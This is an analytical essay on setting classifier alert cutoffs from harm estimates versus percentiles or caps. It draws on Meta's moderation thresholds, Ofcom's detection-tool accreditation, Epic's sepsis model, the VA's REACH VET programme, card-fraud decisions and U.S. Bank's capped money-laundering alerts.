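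The Board's argument about wartime speech is stronger. Few journalists could reach Gaza and internet access was unreliable, so ordinary people's videos were an important source of news and possible evidence of war crimes. Removing them could also withhold information that people on the ground needed for their safety. These losses raise the harm of a false alarm in the formula, while the surge in violent posts raises the harm of a miss. If war triples both, the cutoff should stay where it was. Meta justified its change mainly by the harm of a miss.

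Meta tried to make some mistakes less harmful. When its systems removed a video because it matched a known one, the company withheld the "strike" that would normally count towards suspending the user's account. The Board agreed that this helps but thought it insufficient, because Meta still removes the video.

The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision involves a different failure. A user posted a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drive her away. The user posted it about a week after the attack and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta removed it under a rule against showing identifiable victims at the moment of a terrorist attack. Meta had added a copy of the video to a bank of known material so that its systems could remove identical videos automatically. The lower cutoffs therefore probably had nothing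 to do with this removal.

The Board accepted the original ban, partly because such videos can humiliate hostages and serve their captors. But the harm changed within weeks, as families began sharing the footage to call for the hostages' release and others shared it to answer people who denied the attack. Meta allowed this from about 20 October, at first only for accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, for new posts only, and announced it on 5 December. The Board thought Meta should have acted sooner. Meta could not have learned from a classifier's scores that an exception was needed, because the videos were the same and only people's reasons for sharing them had changed.

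The lower cutoffs were supposed to be temporary, but Meta had still not restored the old ones by 11 December, 65 days after the attack. By then the situation had changed. The Board observed that the Al-Shifa video, unlike the footage of early October, did not involve terrorists broadcasting their own atrocities. The lower cutoffs were based on a judgement of harm, but they stayed in place after that judgement was out of date. An expiry date might have prevented this.

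Two cases that the Board picked from many appeals cannot show how many harmless posts the lower cutoffs removed. The Board had already asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reversed, and it repeated the request. Those figures would have helped estimate how many harmless posts were removed. They matter especially here because an assessment that Meta commissioned had found unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

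### Meta's higher cutoffs in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before taking a post down. It would also end most demotions based on a predicted violation and require more confidence for the rest. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in the company post *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes.

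Under the change, Meta's automated systems would keep looking for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but the company would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer harmful posts as a result. A harm-based rule would also treat severe and minor violations differently, but Meta published no estimate of how it weighed missing harmful posts against removing harmless ones.

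Meta's old mistake rate of 10% to 20% could fit a cutoff that was too low, too high or about right, depending on how bad each error is and how well the classifier ranks posts. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful removal should remove posts that score a third or more. In the example, that means removing 3,000 posts, 37% of them wrongly, and any other cutoff would do more total harm.

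### Sampling what gets through

To see what a higher cutoff lets through, a platform needs to look at posts that its classifiers did not catch. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that land on violating content, by sampling views and having reviewers judge whether the content in each one breaks the rules. Posts with more views therefore count more, which makes prevalence a better guide to harm than a count of posts. However, it counts mild and severe violations within the same category equally.

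Such a sample is useful because the cutoff plays no part in choosing it. On the example filter's first day, 1,800 of the 990,000 outputs that passed were harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 18 harmful outputs, and usually between about 10 and 27. When the model got worse under the rolling top-1% rule, the filter let through 4,500 harmful outputs. A sample of the same size would then contain about 45, revealing a problem that the flag rate and precision did not show.

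Random sampling is inefficient when violations are rare, because reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Platforms can instead sample more heavily from views that a classifier scores as risky and give each of those views less weight in the estimate. Meta does this for some kinds of violation. Errors in the classifier's risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided every view has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

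In early results from the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter and that prevalence had hardly changed for most kinds of violation. The two exceptions were on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own work on reducing mistakes.

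Meta called both increases small. They were small in absolute terms, but the second means that people's exposure to violating graphic content grew by somewhere between 30% and 50% in three months. Whether halving the mistakes was worth that depends on how harmful a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation, which the report did not specify. The cutoffs also may not explain the whole result, since Meta had begun using language models as a second check before some removals.

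For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake, and that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so the first figure could still mean 100 million or more mistaken removals. The other two suggest a moderate improvement on Kaplan's one or two mistakes in ten, if Meta counted mistakes the same way.

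Prevalence rose for several kinds of violation that quarter, and Meta attributed this largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. So although the measure doesn't depend on the cutoff, it does depend on the reviewers and the rules they apply. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. A post that counted as a violation in December might not count in February, so prevalence could fall without any change in what people saw.

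### British standards for detection tools

Meta chose its own cutoffs and reported on its own errors. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a platform to use an accredited tool to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. To be accredited, a tool must meet minimum accuracy standards that a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice.

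Ofcom consulted on this in December 2024. Its main proposal was an audit of how developers build and test their tools, with independent performance tests as a possible second stage. It considered two ways to set a pass mark for the tests. "Prescribed thresholds" would be fixed numbers, such as 95% precision and 75% recall, based on what is acceptable for the kind of content, while "benchmarked thresholds" would be based on the tools' own results. As with thresholds for individual posts, the choice is between harm estimates and observed scores.

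Ofcom provisionally preferred benchmarks to a single fixed minimum. It would not know at accreditation where a platform would use a tool or whether people would check its results. Different harms and settings might each need their own minimum, and a tool with 75% precision on one dataset could do much worse on another. The industry also had no agreed minimum, so a fixed one might be too high for any tool to pass or low enough to admit poor ones. These are reasonable objections to a single minimum, but benchmarks could also admit poor tools if all the tools being compared are poor.

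Ofcom proposed grouping tools by the content they look for and the data they analyse, such as images or text, and testing each group on the same data. It offered two mechanisms for the pass mark:

- Under mechanism A, the mark for each measure is the 75th percentile of the tools tested in the previous period.
- Under mechanism B, the mark is 10% below the result of the best tool in that period.

A tool must meet a minimum standard for F1 and for at least one of precision, recall or speed. The standards would be based on the scores of the first group of tools, and Ofcom would update them after about four years. Ofcom chose F1 because it balances precision and recall when nobody knows whether false positives or false negatives matter more.

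The consultation uses invented results to show how this would work. In the first round, the 75th percentile of seven F1 scores is 74.4, and 10% below the best score is 67.7. Mechanism A accredits two tools and mechanism B three. Delta, one of the two accredited under A, has a precision of 71% and a recall of 80%. Both are below the thresholds for those measures, but Delta qualifies because it is fast. It wrongly flags 11% of harmless items. At those rates, on the million outputs in the example, Delta would catch about 3,500 harmful outputs and flag nearly 110,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 3%.

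The second round has eight new tools. Kappa has the highest F1 of all, at 77.0, but fails under mechanism B because none of its other results comes close enough to the earlier best. Lambda passes with an F1 of 67.9 because of its speed.

Those eight results would set the marks for the third round. If the calculation is continued, the F1 mark under mechanism A falls from 74.4 to about 70.0, even though the best tool has improved, because most of the newcomers are weaker. The tool Epsilon, which failed under mechanism A in the first round with an F1 of 73.7, would now pass without any improvement. Under mechanism B, the mark rises from 67.7 to 69.3. Mechanism A's mark can fall when more weak tools enter because it is a percentile of the field, while mechanism B's is tied to the best tool and falls only if the best result does. For mechanism A, Ofcom's invented figures support the concern of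 participants at a workshop for the consultation that standards might accommodate emerging tools instead of "focussing on acceptable and unacceptable outcomes".

Before ordering a platform to use an accredited tool, Ofcom would have to find that the order was necessary and proportionate, and it could test the tool on that platform. A lenient pass mark for accreditation is therefore less dangerous than it would be if every accredited tool were put into use automatically.

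Ofcom recommended neither kind of mark. Its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology*, published in May 2026 with a draft of the standards, relies on the audit alone. Ofcom wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of independent tests. It also acknowledged a risk that no tool would pass them, which would leave it unable to require the use of any, and said that omitting the tests helped keep the standards no higher than necessary.

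The many numbers in the draft are used to grade evidence. Assessors give each of a developer's answers five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and zero if it is missing or misleading. They then convert the points to a score out of 100. A tool needs 80 for the objective on performance testing, 40 for each other objective, and 60 both overall and for each of four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. If the performance objective had five questions, full marks on four of them would be enough to reach 80.

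A score of 80 therefore does not mean that the tool is right 80% of the time. Developers must measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the tool wrongly flags, and show that their results make the tool suitable for its intended setting. The draft sets no maximum for that rate and no minimum for recall. A regulator could still reject a tool with bad results, but it would have to decide case by case what counts as bad.

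The emphasis on false positives is sensible because the false positive rate, unlike precision, does not depend on the share of illegal material in the test. A platform can therefore apply the rate to its own traffic, provided the test items resemble its users' posts. The National Crime Agency asked for test data with an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal material. Ofcom declined to require a fixed ratio or a common dataset, partly because it could not easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly. The same problem is a reason to doubt results that developers report themselves, and independent tests would have solved it.

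The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, following Ofcom's advice.

Separate rules cover the tools that platforms choose for themselves. According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), the final version that Ofcom announced on 16 November will require large platforms to search public posts for child sexual abuse material, including material nobody has identified before. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A tool that looks for new material has no known copy to match, so its operator has to choose a cutoff.

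In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith criticised an earlier draft of these rules for leaving that choice almost entirely to the platform. The draft told companies to strike an "appropriate" balance between precision and recall and listed matters to consider, such as how common the illegal content is and how well the company can find false positives, but it set no numerical limit on errors. Smith argued that two similar platforms could reach opposite conclusions, that users could not predict whether a lawful post would stay up, and that a court would struggle to judge whether the interference with speech was proportionate. Ofcom had accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. A fixed error limit would be more predictable, but Ofcom would have to justify one number for services with very different users and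 risks.

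## Clinical alerting

Doctors used both kinds of cutoff long before they had software. Laboratories print a reference range beside each blood test and mark results that fall outside it. To set the range, they measure a reference population, usually people presumed healthy, and keep the middle 95% of the results, so one healthy person in 40 is above the range and one in 40 is below it. A decision limit is instead set from evidence about what happens to patients, at the value where treatment or further testing should do more good than harm.

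For cholesterol, a threshold based on the spread of values in the population can be far from one based on harm. Around 1980, total cholesterol in American adults averaged about 210 milligrams per decilitre. If the values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45, the middle 95% ran from 122 to 298, so a laboratory that used the general population as its reference would have called 280 normal. In 1988 the first national guideline for adults classed 240 and above as high. Researchers who followed hundreds of thousands of men had found that deaths from heart disease rose steadily with cholesterol, and that a man at 240 had roughly twice the risk of a man at 200.

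Few people have a cholesterol level above 298 mg/dL, the top of the reference range, while the decision limit of 240 marks a risk that doctors thought worth acting on. On the bell curve used for the reference range, about a quarter of adults were above 240. If worse diets had raised everyone's cholesterol by 20, the top of the reference range would have risen to 318, but the decision limit would have stayed at 240 and 41% of adults would have been above it.

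Reference ranges are useful for the many tests that lack good evidence about outcomes, because an unusual result is a reason to look further. But they also produce false alarms. A healthy person who takes 20 unrelated tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside its range.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Early antibiotics save lives, so many American hospitals use software to help detect sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical record software, released a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and staff get an alert when a score reaches the hospital's cutoff.

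*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). At a cutoff of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Recall was therefore 33% and precision was 12%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much.

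The system's practical value was lower still, because only 183 of the 843 cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The cost formula counts benefit, and an alert has little benefit when doctors are already treating the infection. By that measure, the hospital got one useful alert for every 38 stays flagged.

Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined, since Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone. A hospital cannot use any method to choose a sensible cutoff from labels that don't match the illness its doctors treat.

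### The same cutoff during COVID-19

Alerts at a fixed cutoff can become more frequent when the patient population changes, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a cutoff of 6, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts on an average day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

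Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. A rolling rule that always flagged the top 9% would have cut alerts to about 620 a day in those weeks, but it would not have shown that something had changed, as the fixed cutoff did.

Nurses did not necessarily need to answer all the extra alerts. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy. According to the study, hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Antibiotics do not treat viral infections. If an alert leads to less useful treatment, the benefit of a true positive falls and a harm-based cutoff should rise, even if the patient's risk of organ failure is the same. Keeping the cutoff at 6 therefore meant relying on an earlier judgement about harm that might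 no longer have held.

### Version 2 and local cutoffs

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it first. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cutoff at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one. The last column of the table below is calculated from their figures.

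| Health system | Cutoff for 60% recall | Precision | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | about 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | about 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | about 8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | about 5% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every cutoff. The old version's precision at 60% recall was between 7% and 14%. But a cutoff from one hospital could work very badly at another. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would miss many of the cases it catches at 14.

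Using the same recall target at every hospital can also produce very different ratios of false to true alarms. At 60% recall, Michigan's staff would answer nearly seven false alarms for each true one and Oregon's fewer than three, though sepsis is presumably no more dangerous in Michigan. The researchers chose 60% to make the sites comparable, so a hospital would need some other reason to adopt it.

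The 60% also excludes patients whom the model could not score reliably. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan met the criteria before then. With those patients included, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Epic suggested a cutoff of 25 for a first trial of version 2 of its sepsis model and left the final choice to each hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that cutoff on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. They used the version without local tuning and hid the scores from staff. Recall was 62% and precision was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one.

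Those figures count each stay once, by its highest score. Staff, however, see alerts one at a time and have to decide whether the patient is about to become septic. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. This hourly figure is the relevant one if an alert calls a doctor to the bedside, because that decision concerns the next few hours. The per-stay figure is relevant if the alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the whole stay.

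Version 2's scores rank risk but are not probabilities, so a hospital that wants a harm-based cutoff has to find it using its own records, as Elkan suggested for uncalibrated scores.

### The top 0.1% of veterans

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a percentile in its REACH VET programme to decide whom to contact about suicide risk. Each month a statistical model estimates every patient's risk from 61 items in the medical record, such as earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses and emergency visits. Each VA facility receives the names of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. A coordinator alerts their clinicians, who review the patients' care and get in touch to offer help.

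Developers set the threshold at the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk after finding that the group selected by an early version of the model had a suicide rate about 30 times the average for VA patients. This shows that the model can find people at high risk, but it doesn't show whether contacting patients just below the threshold would also be worthwhile.

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recomputed the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the top 0.1% included 6,276 of 6.28 million patients and 3.4 of 179 suicides. Precision was 0.054%, and 98.1% of the deaths were outside the group. When attempts were also counted, the group included 325 of 2,236 cases a month, and precision rose to 5.2%.

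The percentile cutoff explains part of the low precision. It put 6,276 people in the group, and 179 people died, so even a perfect model could not have exceeded a precision of 2.9%. The model's ranking explains the rest, because it left some of the people who died outside the group.

Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped build the model, thinks the VA could do better with the same money. He told Government Executive (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that a different model, applied only to recently hospitalised patients, would reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide. If he is right, choosing a better group of patients to rank matters more than changing the percentile cutoff.

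Taking the top 0.1% separately at each facility also makes a patient's chance of a call depend on who else goes there. A patient whose score is high enough for a call at a facility with healthier patients might not get one at a facility where more people are in danger. The rule divides work among facilities in proportion to their number of patients, which is convenient for staffing but unrelated to need.

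### When contact is worth its cost

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues (2021) used the consequences of intervening to estimate how accurate a model must be before acting on it is worth the money. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor. Every flagged patient would have a short assessment costing $76, then be offered either follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. The researchers took the effects of both interventions from earlier trials and assumed that they lasted a year.

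A programme counted as worthwhile if it cost the health system at most $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. The table gives the accuracy a model needs to meet this limit when it correctly identifies 95% of the people who will not attempt suicide.

| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed fall in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Recall needed | 17% | 36% |
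| Precision needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

At a precision of 0.07%, seven in 10,000 flagged people would die within the year without a call. If calls prevent 17% of those deaths, staff must contact about 8,500 people to prevent one. At $172 per person, that costs about $1.45 million, equal to the value of roughly ten healthy years at $150,000 each.

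The required precision hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the population's suicide risk, as one would expect from a harm-based rule, but it doubled when they halved the effect of the calls. The recall needed for calls also depended on the value placed on life, rising from 17% to 57% with a limit of $50,000 per healthy year.

These numbers give the precision required of the whole flagged group, but a cutoff has to be justified for the lowest-scoring patients it includes. In the million-output example, blocking everything scored 0.01 or higher gives a precision of 3.5%. An operator who needs at least 2% might accept that, although 90,000 of the 100,000 blocked outputs have only a 1% chance of being harmful. To choose a cutoff, the VA would have to apply the required precision to the patients just below its current one.

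### What happened just below the line

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared the top 0.1% of patients with the next 0.2%, whom the programme did not contact. Within six months, 0.28% of the top group and 0.16% of the next group had died by suicide. This comparison tested below the threshold, even though the researchers wanted the lower group mainly as a control.

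Harris's precision of 0.054% can't be compared directly with the 0.07% that Ross and colleagues require for calls, because Harris counted deaths over 30 days and Ross over a year. Over six months, the top group's figure is already four times that requirement, and the next group's is more than twice. If calls work as well as Ross and colleagues assumed, the VA should be contacting more people.

Cost alone would not rule this out. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of VA patients would select around 310,000 people. Assessing and calling each of them once a year at Ross's prices would cost about $54 million, a tenth of the $522 million that the VA spent on suicide prevention in 2022. Finding the staff might be harder. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams already made it difficult to reach veterans who didn't respond.

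A more serious doubt is whether the calls prevent deaths. McCarthy and colleagues compared changes in the two groups with changes in similar groups from before the programme began. REACH VET patients kept more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions, and were about five percentage points less likely to have a recorded suicide attempt (two points before adjusting for age and sex). The comparison showed no detectable effect on deaths.

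A longer follow-up had the same result. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, estimated that the suicide rate over 12 months was 1.25 times what it would have been without the programme (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67). Over 24 months the ratio was 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24). Suicide is rare enough that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

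The effect assumed for calls, a 17% reduction, corresponds to a ratio of 0.83. The 12-month result is hard to reconcile with that ratio, though the 24-month result is compatible with it. REACH VET patients were also receiving the VA's other suicide prevention services, so the programme may have added less than calls did in the trials. Most of those trials involved people who had sought emergency care. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested such contact on outpatients identified by a model, and recommended pilot studies before any large programme.

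The harm-based calculation supports contacting more veterans only if contact saves lives, and the best evidence so far is discouraging. The same evidence counts against contacting even the present 0.1%. The VA did examine whether contact saves lives, and twice published disappointing results, although a percentile threshold makes it easy to run a programme for years without checking.

In June 2025, the VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0, which draws on 650 predictors and data from more than seven million veterans. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new model as better at identifying cases. A better ranking would put more of the people who will die above any given percentile cutoff, but it cannot make up for contact that doesn't help them.

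An English example uses a probability of suicide as the cutoff, which the OxMIS tool estimates for people with severe mental illness. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports a simulation in which giving extra care to patients with a risk above 1% saved money and slightly improved health. Unlike the VA's rule, this cutoff would select more patients if more of them were in danger.

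### Alert fatigue as a cost

In the calculations so far, each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm. But people who get many alerts may start to ignore them, including the true ones. This is alert fatigue, and it means that an extra alert about one patient can harm another.

One of the better measurements comes from primary care, where electronic records remind doctors about overdue tests and vaccinations. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. Suppose each extra reminder lowers the response to all of them by 30%. Two reminders then get 1.4 times as many responses as one, and three get 1.47 times as many, but four get only 1.37 times as many, so the fourth does more harm than good even if it is correct.

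That figure may not carry over to sepsis. Visits with many reminders differ from visits with few, so the reminders may not explain the whole fall. A nurse is also presumably slower to dismiss a warning of sepsis than a note about a vaccination. Michigan's decision to switch off its alerts in 2020 shows that staff can reach a limit, but the alert counts don't show how many true warnings staff had begun to ignore.

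Even a modest loss of attention can change the best cutoff. Suppose the example filter pages a person about each flagged output instead of blocking it, and the operator thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a false page. If people act on every page, the cutoff should be 0.01, which produces 100,000 pages a day. But suppose they act on only 60% of pages at that volume, and on 90% with a cutoff of 0.1, which produces 10,000 pages a day. They then stop 2,340 harmful outputs a day with the cutoff at 0.1, but only 2,100 with it at 0.01, where they also receive 89,100 more false pages. The lower cutoff is worth using only if people act on more than about 80% of the pages it produces.

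The cost formula can include this effect. Let r be the share of alerts that people act on, d the amount by which r falls with one more alert, and T the number of true cases among the alerts already sent. If every false alert costs the same whether or not anyone acts on it, one more alert is worth sending when

p ≥ (C_FP + B_TP × d × T) / (C_FP + B_TP × r).

With no fatigue, r is 1 and d is 0, and the cutoff is the ordinary harm-based one. Fatigue raises the cutoff in two ways: the alert is less likely to get a response, and it makes people less likely to respond to the T true cases. Because alerts compete for attention, somewhat as patients compete for beds, the cutoff now depends on the other cases in the batch, unlike in the ordinary formula.

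### Whether to cap alerts

A hospital can have a good reason to limit alerts by workload. If nurses can properly assess 40 patients in a shift but receive 80 names, someone has to decide in a hurry which 40 to skip, and using the model's ranking may be a better way to choose. The VA's practice of listing a fixed share of patients seems to have helped keep the workload manageable. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of the patients on the list in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021. They might not have reviewed as large a share of a list several times as long.

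The COVID-19 figures show the danger of capping alerts to match staffing. If the 24 hospitals had capped alerts at the earlier 953 a day, staff would have kept a familiar workload, but they would have missed about 410 alerts a day while the average patient became sicker. Some of those alerts were surely useless, but a cap removes alerts based on the number of nurses, regardless of the patients' risk. A manager who sees a steady count of alerts also has no reason to ask for more staff.

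Some evidence also suggests that sepsis alerts save lives despite their low precision. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies that measured deaths. It found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems than without them. The alerts may not account for all of this difference, since a hospital that installs them may improve its sepsis care in other ways at the same time. But if they account for even part of it, a cap that suppresses true alerts could lead to more deaths.

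How a hospital limits alerts matters as much as how many it allows. Hospitals commonly mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour mute, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which silenced the alert that would have come at the right time. The loss may be smaller on a real ward, where a nurse who had an alert three hours ago might still be watching the patient. Even so, a mute that lifts when the score rises sharply would be safer.

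The burden also falls unevenly. In the Massachusetts data, patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of stays and, calculating from the published rates, about 60% of flagged stays. A hospital-wide cap could therefore leave nurses on a ward for older patients overwhelmed and nurses elsewhere with almost no alerts. Raising the cutoff for older patients would even out the work, but some older patients would then get no alert at a level of risk that would trigger one for a younger patient.

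Hospitals can often reduce the burden of each alert instead. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could screen flagged patients before anyone calls a doctor. Staff would assess between four and eight alerts for each one that preceded sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay, compared with 21 to 35 when sepsis had to follow within 12 hours. If a false alarm takes up a minute of a meeting instead of interrupting a medication round, the harm-based cutoff falls, and the hospital can watch more patients with the same staff.

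## Fraud and money-laundering detection

A bank approving card payments can put a monetary value on its errors more easily than a hospital can. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it may lose the whole sum. If it declines a genuine one, it loses a fee and annoys a customer, who may use another card next time. Because payment amounts vary, no single cutoff on the probability of fraud suits every payment.

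### A cutoff that moves with the sum

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the sum the bank would lose, and c the cost of declining a genuine payment. Approving costs p × L on average and declining costs (1 − p) × c, so the bank should decline when

p × L > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose a false decline costs a bank £5 and a payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Declining it costs £4.90 on average. Approving it costs an average of 40p if the payment is for £20 and £40 if it is for £2,000, so the bank should approve the smaller payment and decline the larger one. At this level of risk, it should decline payments above £245.

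The rule is the earlier harm-based formula with a cost ratio of L/c, which gives a cutoff of c/(c + L):

| Payment | Cost ratio | Decline when the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 4 | 20% |
| £45 | 9 | 10% |
| £245 | 49 | 2% |
| £2,000 | 400 | 0.25% |

Suppose there are 1,000 payments of £20 and 1,000 of £2,000, each with a 2% chance of fraud, and declining a legitimate payment costs £5. Approving them all would cost £40,400 on average, and declining them all would cost £9,800. Approving the small ones and declining the large ones would cost £5,300, but a cutoff on probability alone can't separate the two groups, because all 2,000 payments have the same score.

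Acting on the top 1% of scores has the same fault. A bank that does this might decline a £20 payment with a 15% chance of fraud, an expected loss of £3, but approve a £2,000 payment with a 1% chance, an expected loss of £20. A bank whose staff can check only a few payments should generally start with those that have the highest expected loss.

The cost of a false decline can also rise with the size of the payment. If it is £5 plus 1% of the payment, wrongly declining £2,000 costs £25, and the cutoff rises from 0.25% to 1.2%. The cutoff then never falls much below 1%, however large the payment.

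Banks can also hold a payment and contact the customer, which does less harm than declining it. If a check costs £1 when the payment is genuine and always stops a fraud, then at a 2% risk of fraud it is worth making for any payment above £49. Checks work less well when a criminal has persuaded the customer to send the money, because the customer may insist the payment is genuine. If the check stops only half of these frauds, the £49 minimum rises to £98.

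Criminals can exploit a rule that looks at each payment separately. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, found some evidence of scammers getting victims to make several smaller payments instead of one large one. At a 2% risk, the bank would approve each of ten £200 payments because the expected loss on each is £4, but the expected loss on all ten is £40. A bank that thinks more payments are likely to follow the first should include them in the sum at stake.

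The rule also needs accurate probabilities at the very bottom of the scale. The cutoff for a £2,000 payment is one fraud in 400, so a bank would have to follow up about 4,000 payments scored near that level to find ten frauds. Reports can also arrive late. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, and says scams reported late tend to involve larger sums. A model trained on last quarter's reports would therefore treat many of the largest scams as honest payments.

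### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

A bank that misses money laundering usually loses nothing directly. The launderer pays fees like any other customer, and the harm falls on the victims of the crime behind the money. With L at zero, a bank following the rule above would never investigate anyone.

American law requires banks to monitor transactions. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve money from illegal activity, evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. The reports go to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau.

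U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, limited its monitoring to what a small staff could handle. The main accounts of the case are FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). Each month the bank's software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. A separate set of 22 rules, called queries, looked for specific signs of money laundering.

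The bank followed the software vendor's advice to set a fixed number of alerts a month, which amounts to a top-K rule, rather than choosing a score that stood for some level of risk. It cut the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

The caps saved money on staff. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee wrote that the number of query alerts they worked was "based solely on staffing levels". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

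### What the bank found below its cutoff

From 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests, sampling query alerts just under the caps. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%.

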